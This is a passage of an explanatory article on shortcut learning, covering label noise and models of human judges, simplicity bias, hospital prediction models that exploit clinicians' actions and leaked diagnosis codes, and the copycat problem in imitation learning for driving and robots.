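An artefact that is unrelated to the model's inputs gives it no shortcut, as with the hate-speech posts that each annotator saw in a different random order. The same holds for shuffled essays, even if graders become stricter as they go. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction for an essay is the average grade of all essays with the same inputs:

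prediction = average deserved grade + average distortion, given the inputs

After shuffling, the second term is the same for every kind of essay, so it lowers all the predictions equally. The distortion acts as label noise, which is random error in the labels. With enough essays, the random part cancels out if the model averages over similar cases instead of memorising each label.

Missed labels matter more when a model must answer yes or no. Suppose annotators overlook one in five hateful posts at random. If 60% of the posts with a certain wording are hateful, only 48% will be labelled hateful, so a model that answers yes above 50% will answer no for these posts.

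Averaging can make a model of a judge more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their scores on a personality questionnaire. He fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings and 0.31 for the models' predictions. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on for 86% of the psychologists, and for 79% when Goldberg built the models from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest.

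His explanation is that boredom, fatigue and distraction lead people to judge the same case differently on different days. The weighted sum leaves these variations out because they are unrelated to the scores. The pooled ratings support this explanation. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that average correlated at only 0.33. Pooling had already removed most of the noise, so there was little left for the model to remove.

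Goldberg also gave the condition for a model to win. Its gain in correlation over the judge is

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis (0.46 in his data).
- Rₛ is how well such a sum predicts the judge's ratings (about 0.77).
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums (0.68).
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, and reflects valid knowledge that the judge uses but the model misses (0.08).

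The first term, about 0.07 here, is what the model gains by being consistent. The second, about 0.05, is what it loses by leaving out some of the judge's knowledge. The difference of roughly 0.03 matches the observed improvement. Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that modelling the judge brings a slight improvement under almost any realistic conditions.

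Much of the improvement apparently comes from adding up sensible cues in the same way every time, so it doesn't show that the model has captured the judge's expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares models of judges with models whose weights were random except that each had the right sign. On Goldberg's data, the random-weight models had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses, almost the same as the models of the psychologists, and a model with equal weights reached 0.34.

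Averaging removes only the errors that are unrelated to the inputs. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of those judges will weight it wrongly too. His models used only questionnaire scores as inputs. If the inputs had included the hour of each rating, a model could have learned the effects of fatigue as well.

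Noise can help in another way when the records include what happened after the decision. A recruiter who is biased but inconsistent will sometimes hire people the bias would normally exclude, and their later performance can reveal the mistake. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which algorithms can correct a human bias only if the decisions in the training data are noisy enough; otherwise they preserve the bias or make it worse.

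### More records and larger models

More records get rid of accidental correlations. In 100 phone repairs, an irrelevant detail such as whether the serial number is odd could easily agree with the outcome 55% or even 60% of the time. In 10,000 repairs, the agreement will almost always be within one percentage point of 50%. The time slot's 90% agreement comes from the way the shop works, so it persists in a larger dataset, though it will disappear when the bookings change. More records only help the model estimate it more precisely, with a typical error of three points for 100 repairs and 0.3 points for 10,000.

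Simplicity bias complicates this, because the cue that a network prefers can change with the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a candidate model, in bits, is

cost = L + N × D

where L is the length of the model's own description, N is the number of records, and D is the average number of extra bits per record needed to correct its imperfect predictions. If a model based on the core feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one based on the shortcut, but saves 0.1 bits per record, it becomes the cheaper choice above 20,000 records.

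More data therefore helps when the core feature is harder to learn than the artefact but more predictive. It does harm when the artefact is harder to learn but more predictive, because the network will learn it given enough data. Marty and colleagues produced both outcomes with images of digits. As the data grew, the network switched from a simple colour cue to the digit's shape, but in another version it switched from the shape to a large set of watermarks that predicted the label more reliably. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually. In the repair shop, the slot is both simpler and more predictive than the battery reading, so no number of similar records would cause a switch. Records from shops with different booking habits could, because they would make the slot less predictive.

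The theory treats each candidate model as using a separate set of features, which real models rarely do. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) makes a similar simplification in its mathematical account of simplicity bias by assigning core and spurious features to separate parts of the network. Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature simple. Shah and colleagues count cuts, whereas Marty and colleagues consider a feature simple if a network can learn it from few examples. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

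Larger networks did not solve the problem in these experiments. Shah and colleagues found that even a network with 2,000 hidden units relied completely on the simple feature, and Hermann and colleagues found that extra layers made the bias worse. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, might help. Marty and colleagues suggest that it makes complex core features easier to learn, so a network needs fewer records before it uses them. But Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs still relied too much on the background behind the birds.

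## How much of a hospital model's accuracy comes from what clinicians did and when?

A hospital's record of a blood test includes the result and when a clinician requested it. The result describes the patient's body, and the request often shows what the clinician was worried about. A model can use either to make predictions. If most of its accuracy comes from the requests, its predictions mainly repeat what clinicians already suspected, and they will stay accurate only while clinicians keep working in the same way.

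### A normal result at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results and the timing of 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted survival. Their data covered 669,452 patients who had visited one of two large Boston hospitals during a one-year period, and the models predicted whether each patient would still be alive three years after that period ended. For each kind of test, one model used the result (the value, and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low) and another used the timing (the hour and the day of the week). Both also used the patient's age, sex and race. For 210 kinds of test, the researchers built further models that included the patient's previous test of the same kind, with the number of hours between the two tests added to the timing model.

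In this last comparison, the timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 kinds of test and worse for 56. For the other 36, neither predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. The published figure of 68% excludes those 36.

The white blood cell count, which rises in bacterial infections, shows how the timing can outweigh the result. Overall, a normal count is a good sign: 94.3% of patients with one survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But some patients with normal counts did no better than patients with abnormal ones, or much worse, depending on when the test took place:

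| Normal count | Survived | Abnormal count | Survived (low / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 a.m. | 85.4% | At 4 p.m. | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% / 95.3% |

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 5% of patients tested at 4 p.m. and 40% of those tested at 4 a.m. are gravely ill. The count is abnormal in 50% of the gravely ill and 10% of the others. An abnormal result then multiplies the odds of grave illness by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a normal one multiplies them by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

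- Abnormal at 4 p.m.: 5/95 × 5 = 0.26, which is a 21% chance of grave illness.
- Normal at 4 a.m.: 40/60 × 0.56 = 0.37, which is a 27% chance.

The normal result still lowers the night patient's risk from 40% to 27%, but not by enough to make up for a much higher starting risk.

Agniel and colleagues attribute the higher risk to doctors mostly seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of a test can reflect what somebody already suspected. The hour also indicates where the patient was. Early-morning tests were much more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients, and adjusting for this explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival. If a ward takes blood from everyone before the morning round, a 4 a.m. test shows that the patient is ill enough to be on the ward, but not whether a doctor was worried that night. The hour may also carry some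 biological information, because certain blood values rise and fall over the day.

Most of the advantage of timing came from repeated tests. When the models had only one test per patient, the best single predictor was the value or its flag for 126 kinds of test, and the hour or weekday for 118. With the previous test included, the value or flag was best for 68 kinds and a timing variable for 130. In 76 of those 130, the best predictor was the interval between the tests, which may be informative because a doctor who repeats a blood count within a day usually has a reason.

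Whether a test request is a bad sign depends on the test. Having had the test was associated with higher odds of death for 211 of the 272 kinds, but with lower odds for 22, including cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups. A model therefore has to learn what each kind of request indicates about the patient, which can differ between hospitals.

Agniel and colleagues found that timing carries useful information for most kinds of test, but their study doesn't show how much a model with the whole record would rely on it. They deliberately kept their models simple, and a model with one kind of test and three facts about the patient has little other information to use.

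### Predicting death from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how accurate a model could be using only a list of what clinicians did, without any measurements. They used itemised hospital charges, which record that a patient had a test but not the result. One patient with a heart attack, for example, had charges for aspirin, a room with heart monitoring, a drug against blood clots and two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases).

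The researchers trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using the charges from the first day, the patient's demographic details and what the hospital knew on admission. They compared the results with published models that had used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results:

| Outcome | AUROC with charges | AUROC with full records |
|---|---|---|
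| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the two sets of results close. When predicting deaths, the model with charges achieves 87% of the full-record model's improvement over guessing (0.39 out of 0.45). But it puts 11 in every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with 5 for the full-record model, so one could equally say that using the full record removes more than half of the errors.

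The comparison is also rough because the two kinds of model used different patients and covered different lengths of time. The full-record models used 24 hours of data for each of 216,221 patients at two hospitals. The charges covered only the first calendar day, so a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m. contributed half an hour of data. With a full day of charges, the gap might have been smaller.

The 0.89 doesn't measure the clinicians' contribution alone. Even the models with only demographic and admission details captured most of the signal, according to Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, so some of the accuracy comes from plain facts such as the patient's age. The charges also contain traces of the missing measurements. A doctor who sees a high troponin result prescribes a drug against clots, and the drug appears on the bill:

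illness → test result → doctor's belief → treatment → charge

The study establishes that a high AUROC alone is no evidence that a model has detected something in the measurements that the doctors missed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a model that relies on doctors' actions as looking over their shoulders, and they give an example of how it can fail. A doctor who fears a dangerous condition orders a test for it. The result is normal, so the doctor rules the condition out, but the model still rates the patient as high-risk because the doctor ordered the test. If the doctor then orders more tests to find the reason for the high rating, those tests may raise the predicted risk further, and the new records will no longer resemble the ones the model trained on.

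The same action can also mean different things for different patients. A troponin test is routine for someone with a known heart attack but a sign of alarm for someone recovering from a hip operation. The researchers trained a separate model on heart attack patients alone, and it predicted the outcomes of later heart attack patients better than the general model did, although the general model had far more data. The general model has to work out from the other charges which kind of patient had the test, whereas the specialised model relies on a diagnosis a doctor has already made.

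### Counting measurements in intensive care

A cleaner comparison uses the same patients and varies the models' inputs. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) did this in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, with 23,426 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The models predicted whether a patient would die in the next 12 hours. A model with only the number of measurements and the time between them reached an AUROC of 0.76. A model with the measured values and the patient's basic characteristics reached 0.85, and a model with all of these inputs reached 0.86.

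Counting the measurements thus gives a fair prediction without any blood pressure or laboratory values. But the counts add almost nothing once the values are available, a gain within the margin of error. The counts and the values evidently carry overlapping information, because staff check patients with alarming values more often.

The overlap doesn't show which of the two the combined model relies on. The model could rely heavily on the counts and still score 0.86, just as a random forest can use either the hour or the case's order in the day. The difference would show only if the staff changed how often they take measurements. Even a table of values contains process information, since a blank cell shows that nobody took the measurement, and a model can learn from the blanks unless somebody fills them in carefully.

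The counts performed worse here than the charges did in the study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that intensive care leaves less to the doctor's discretion. Every patient in the sample had an arterial line, a tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously, and nurses in such units check many other signs on a schedule. Because these measurements are routine, they are weak evidence of what clinicians suspected.

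Shi and colleagues also found that staff didn't measure all patients equally often. After adjusting for severity of illness and other characteristics, they estimated 34.2 blood pressure readings in the first 24 hours for white patients, 32.8 for Black patients and 32.4 for Hispanic patients. Patients aged 18 to 30 had about 10 temperature readings, and those over 65 had about 12. These gaps are small, and a severity score may miss differences in how ill people were. Still, a model that treats frequent measurement as a sign of danger would slightly underestimate the risk of patients whom staff measure less often for reasons unrelated to their health.

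One way to check a model that sees only test requests is to evaluate it separately on patients admitted by day and by night. If it ranks patients equally well in both groups, its accuracy can't come mainly from the hour of admission or from thinner staffing at night. But it could still depend entirely on clinicians' suspicion, because at any hour doctors request more tests for the patients who worry them.

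### The scanner in the picture

A developer can delete the column that gives the hour of a test from a table of records, but can't do the same with an X-ray. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) examined what a model can learn from 23,557 hip X-rays taken at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They used a neural network pretrained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then trained simple models to predict 20 variables from those numbers.

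All 20 predictions were better than guessing. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner's model and 0.98 for its manufacturer. The image predicted whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority about as well as it predicted the fracture itself (AUROC 0.79 and 0.78).

A model given only process variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority flag, also predicted fractures. It reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. These variables predict fractures because of how hospitals sort patients. Someone who has fallen and can't stand gets an urgent X-ray on a machine in the emergency department, while someone with an old ache goes to a clinic with a different machine. The priority flag also records what the doctor suspected.

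This could produce a respectable AUROC if, for example, 80% of the X-rays with fractures came from the emergency scanner, but only 30% of those without. A model that relies only on the scanner would give all emergency X-rays the same high score and all others the same lower score. In a random pair of one fractured and one healthy hip, the fracture would score higher with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The two would tie with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC would be 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. If 80% of the healthy hips in the test also came from the emergency scanner, the AUROC would drop to 0.5.

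Badgeley and colleagues did something similar with their real test images. For each X-ray with a fracture they picked one without, and in successive versions of the test they made the two patients more and more alike:

| How they picked the X-rays without fractures | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
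| Also similar process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a margin of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. Nearly all its apparent skill came from recognising the kind of patient and the circumstances of the X-ray. These two contributions are hard to separate because matching patients on symptoms also evened out fracture rates between the two most common scanners.

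The researchers' design choices probably made this outcome more likely. They shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can blur a thin crack, and they had only 572 X-rays with fractures for training. They also reduced the network's output to the ten combinations of numbers that varied most across the images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so the fracture model's input largely reflected which scanner was used.

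A better hip fracture model, developed by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, kept its AUROC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with its predictions. That model located the hip joint first and then examined it at high resolution. It also had about twice as many training images, with a much higher share of fractures, and its labels had been partly checked by hand. The test was less strict because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on. Even so, the contrast suggests that a network relies on the circumstances when its image resolution and number of training examples make the fracture itself hard to detect.

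A radiologist who uses such a model can count the same evidence twice. If the priority flag multiplies the odds of a fracture by four, a radiologist who knows about the flag already takes that into account. A model that has picked up the flag from the image may multiply the odds by four again, raising them sixteenfold instead of fourfold. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together.

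### Diagnoses from after the event

Information about the scanner and the priority flag is available when the model makes its prediction. Hospital databases also contain information recorded later, and training on it is label leakage. A common source is billing diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalise only after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this leakage by training three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from the codes of the same admission, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

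The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that had used much more of the record. Among the strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The odds of dying were about 220 times as high for a patient with a cardiac arrest code as for an otherwise similar patient without one. These codes would not help a doctor on the first day, when the same patient's record might contain only "abdominal pain".

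Removing the obvious codes would not be enough, because one of the models also used the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which is not directly related to dying. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such a minor problem only when the patient has nothing worse, so the code is a sign of stability. If so, the model is learning from what staff had time to attend to, which is the reverse of the suspicion route.

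Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used the MIMIC databases. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation states that these codes are assigned after discharge. The review doesn't show how much each study's accuracy depended on information from after discharge. Some codes, such as those for diabetes or a broken leg, describe conditions that doctors know about early on. But the databases store only the final list of codes, not when each diagnosis became known, so researchers can't separate the early diagnoses from the late ones.

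### Sepsis alerts before and after treatment

Leakage can also occur when every input has the right time stamp, if the evaluation includes predictions that come too late to be useful. The clearest example is a model sold by Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records. The model calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives, every 20 minutes.

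Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the usual threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Of the 843 cases it caught, only 183 had not been treated promptly with antibiotics, so there were about 38 stays with an alert for each one in which an alert might have sped up treatment.

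In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how the model's accuracy depends on what clinicians have already done. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cutoff time, and they compared three cutoffs. The earliest was the first sign that clinicians were acting: a request for a blood culture or lactate test (both used when doctors suspect sepsis), or an order for antibiotics or intravenous fluids.

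| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians began to act as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after patients met the official criteria for sepsis, so it is a weak measure of how well the model predicts sepsis. The second row uses the usual test for such a model, and its result agrees with that of Wong and colleagues. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had started to act before the patient met the criteria, so the second row still includes many scores from patients whom clinicians were already testing or treating. Without those scores, the model did no better than chance, and its alerts were right 5% of the time, about the same as picking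 patients at random.

One would expect this if the model relied on the suspicion route. Accuracy fell most, to 0.53, when the cut-off was the request for a blood culture alone, and hardly at all, to 0.61, when it was the order for fluids. Doctors request a blood culture when they suspect a bloodstream infection, whereas fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids.

Some of the fall may have other causes. An earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data, as Kamran and colleagues point out, and this would lower its accuracy even if the model ignored clinicians' actions. Patients observed for longer also have more chances of a high score, because the evaluation takes the highest score of each stay. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the typical stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. This difference could help to explain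 why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. Doctors may also order a lactate test or antibiotics without suspecting sepsis, so the cut-off only approximates when they began to suspect it.

In another evaluation, which covered several hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in these hospitals' patients, so the finding doesn't show that differences in testing habits were responsible.

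Researchers also disagree about when sepsis begins, and the answer affects every figure in the table. Epic had reported better results than Wong and colleagues found. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considers the billing codes it used to define sepsis too imprecise. Agniel and colleagues note that such codes can depend more on what an insurer will pay for than on why the patient came. A model trained on them may learn billing habits along with the disease, because the labels reflect both.

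Many developers train sepsis models on labels from Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), 153 clinicians at three medical centres read case descriptions and said when they would start treatment. Their answers differed from the Sepsis-3 onset times. A model can therefore predict the official onset correctly and still alert at a different time from when a doctor would want to start treatment.

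## Why do models that imitate people repeat the previous action?

The frames of a driving recording follow one another closely, unlike essays or X-rays, which are separate cases. The right action in one frame is usually right in the next. Imitation learning uses such recordings to train a model, called a policy, to output the action a person took, given what the person saw. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, every frame is an ordinary training example with the person's action as its label.

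A single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so developers often give a driving policy the last few frames too. Those frames also show what the driver was just doing. Because people change their actions slowly, the previous action predicts the next one very well but rarely causes it. When a policy learns to repeat the previous action, researchers call this the copycat problem.

### A car at a red light

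Suppose a recording has 100 frames. The driver brakes when a light turns red in frame 21, waits, and accelerates when it turns green in frame 81. In every other frame, the action is the same as in the frame before. A policy that always copies the previous action scores 98%, and is wrong only at the two moments that called for a decision. A policy that uses the light but misclassifies it in 5% of the frames scores 95%. Training favours the copying policy, and testing on held-out recordings does too, because drivers change their actions just as rarely in those.

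In the recording, a policy that copies the previous action gets only one frame wrong when the light turns green. The driver accelerates in frame 81, so copying is right again in frame 82. Once the policy controls the car, the previous action is its own. It brakes in frame 81, so it also brakes in frame 82, and the car never moves. The recordings don't show how to recover either, because no driver sat through a green light.

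In a causal diagram, this is:

previous action ← traffic light → next action

When the policy is driving, the previous action is its own output and no longer correlates with the right action. This shortcut can therefore fail on the first drive, even if the roads and traffic are the same as in the training data, whereas a hospital model's shortcut may keep working until somebody changes a schedule.

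A similar shortcut works on recordings of real driving. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested a model that received the car's own motion but no camera images. The model performed strongly on nuScenes, a collection of recordings that researchers commonly use to evaluate driving models.

### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. The lamp is on in almost every frame of a long stop, so a policy can learn to brake when the lamp is on. It then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the lamp is still off. If the dashboard were covered, the same network would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

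De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks and Atari games, where they printed a small symbol for the previous action on the screen. Policies that saw the symbol needed many more demonstrations to play as well as policies that didn't, or never played as well. In Pong, the policies that saw the symbol predicted held-back demonstrations better but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in a video game, in which a policy that saw the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't. When driving, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

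*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* by Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describes a related failure called the inertia problem. Their policy received one image and the car's current speed. In the training data a stopped car nearly always stays stopped, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They trained versions of the policy on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. The share of test drives that failed because the car didn't move rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Codevilla and colleagues explain that examples of common behaviour accumulate in the data faster than examples of rare reactions.

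They partly fixed this by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image. To do this, it must pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free space, which makes it less dependent on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues measured copying directly. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On all six simulated robots they tested, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than those of the expert it had learned from. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was an eighth as large for the imitator as for the expert. The more predictable the imitator was compared with its expert,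 the worse it tended to perform, and some robots trained to run never started moving.

These three teams used computer programs as demonstrators in their own experiments, so the results show how copying arises but not how often human demonstrations lead to it.

### Four remedies

**Asking the expert.** In a method called DAgger, the policy controls the car, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it gets into. Developers add these answers to the training data, which then include cars standing at green lights with the label "accelerate", where repeating the previous action is wrong. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a simulated walking robot scored 701 points with 100 such answers and 2,170 with 1,000. Plain imitation scored 592, and the expert scored 2,428.

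De Haan and colleagues needed fewer answers. They trained one policy that could act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then searched for the subset it should use. They either asked an expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions, or let the policy act and recorded its score. Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, so they estimated each input's contribution from a sample of trials. In two control tasks, tens of trials were enough to identify the true causes and exclude the previous action. The method requires inputs that separate causes from irrelevant facts, and such inputs are difficult to get from camera images.

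A policy that sees only the current image can't copy the previous action, but it also loses useful information such as speed. A compromise is to blank out the earlier frames at random during training, so the policy can't depend on them.

**Removing the previous action.** Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which summarises the frames, and a decoder, which chooses an action from the summary. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the summary, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Since the previous and next actions are usually the same, removing all information about the previous action would also remove what the decoder needs to choose the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the encoder has no incentive to remove information the two actions share. The walking robot's score rose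 from 592 to 1,296. A humanoid robot improved only from 565 to 671, while the expert it imitated scored 4,963. Gains were slight with camera images.

**Weighting the moments of change.** In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued that copying the previous action gives a lower error than driving well when the action changes in fewer frames than a good policy gets wrong. In the traffic light example, the action changes in 2% of frames, and the good policy gets 5% wrong. Their method first trains a small network to predict each action from the earlier actions alone, then gives more weight to the frames where that network fails. If the two changes at the traffic light count ten times as much as other frames, the copying policy's weighted error rises from 2% to 17% (20/118). The good policy's error stays at about 5% if its mistakes are evenly spread.

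The same paper compared all four approaches in dense simulated traffic. In one version of the test the policy received the car's speed, and in the other it had to work it out from the images:

| Policy | Success with speed given | Success without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Current and earlier images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Earlier images blanked at random | 34.0% | 25.3% |
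| Previous action removed by an adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| 120,000 questions to the expert | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Higher weight on moments of change | 43.4% | 36.8% |

Weighting did best, but when the policy already knew the speed, weighting only made up for the harm the earlier images did. Its clear advantage is in the second column, where the policy needs those images. Very high weights caused new failures, and some cars no longer stayed in their lane. Mislabelled frames could also get a high weight, because they too are hard to predict from the earlier actions.

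### Robots with longer memories

Many newer robot policies learn from people who operate the robot by remote control. A common type is the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion policies were far less predictable from their previous actions than the demonstrators were, while older policies that output a single best guess were more predictable. They conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of the past, though jerky movements could also make actions less predictable.

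Their remedy does the opposite of the adversarial one. It trains the policy to reproduce its past actions along with the future ones, which forces the policy to retain information about them. When the policy runs, it generates several candidate sequences and carries out the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. This tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories.

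Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, still found signs of replay on real robots. One task was to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. A policy given a long history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were playing back a demonstration. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the training data. Skilled operators rarely fumble, so a robot that misses a grasp soon has a history unlike any in that data.

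Another of their experiments, on a task that involved entering a password, supports this explanation. They also trained the policy to report how many buttons it had pressed. It became more accurate on human demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate from 56% to 19%. Training the policy to predict longer sequences of future actions did help, presumably because it can't predict the next fifty frames by repeating the last action, as it can for the next frame.

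Mark and colleagues instead used a model that can answer questions about images to pick out key events, such as marshmallows falling into the bowl. They gave the policy only those moments and the present, so failed grasps no longer made its history look unfamiliar. Across four real tasks, the policy succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the method of Torne and colleagues, 12.8% for a policy with the plain history and 14.4% for one with no history.

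Researchers disagree about how much copying contributes to the failures of policies with long histories. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that plain histories often worked well, given enough demonstrations and a suitable network. When policies with long histories failed, they usually failed to carry out the movement, and those that completed it mostly remembered what they had to do. On a version of the marshmallow task, a policy with 92 frames of history had a high success rate after only 100 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that overfitting to small datasets causes the failures, and they note that nobody has rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

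More data helped here, although it had made the problem with stopped cars worse. This may be because more hours of ordinary driving mostly add frames in which copying the previous action is right, while more demonstrations of a difficult grasp show the robot new situations. In some designs, no amount of data can help. For example, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a component for correcting a robot's actions that can match part of its training target exactly by copying its input. The same paper notes that no remedy for one kind of causal confusion has yet been shown to work for another.

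### Which laboratory made the recording

Robot demonstrations also reflect how people organised the recording. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million demonstrations, combines datasets from many sources, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead moved to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection, because they had learned to use the look of a scene as a proxy for the task.

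Xing and colleagues worked out how strong this connection is when two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no tasks. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each reveals the other), it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, added up in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, combined freely, C is 8 and the connection falls to 0.33. Variety helps only if people mix the viewpoints and tasks. When the researchers used ten viewpoints instead of two but gave each task its own, the policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

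They confirmed this with a real robot arm, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, and two cameras that each recorded a different task. When they swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised the success rate to 75%. Using software instead to generate each scene from the other camera's viewpoint raised it to 55% without new recordings.

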